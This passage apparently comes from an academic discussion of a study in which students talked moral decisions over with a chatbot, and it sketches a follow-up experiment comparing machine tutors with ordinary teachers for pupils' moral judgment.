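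This result casts some doubt on the assumption that people reason better when a machine challenges them. Perhaps students explained themselves more because they felt at ease, or because they imitated the way the chatbot wrote. But the measure counts whether people gave reasons, not whether the reasons were good or whether they had doubted their own view, so a friendly chatbot may just have encouraged them to justify what they already thought. Few students changed their decisions, and their initial decision mattered more than whether they had talked to a chatbot. Their written explanations hardly became more complex either.

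A school would have to tell pupils that their tutor was a machine, which might change how they talked to it. The school would also want to know how the lessons affected pupils' moral judgment months later. To find out, researchers could give some classes a machine tutor that questioned pupils about their moral judgments, some a machine tutor that taught their town's moral judgments, and some only their usual teacher. At the end of the year, they could remove the machines and ask every pupil about a case that nobody had discussed. For example, pupils might have to notice without prompting that an old man in a story had never been asked what he wanted.
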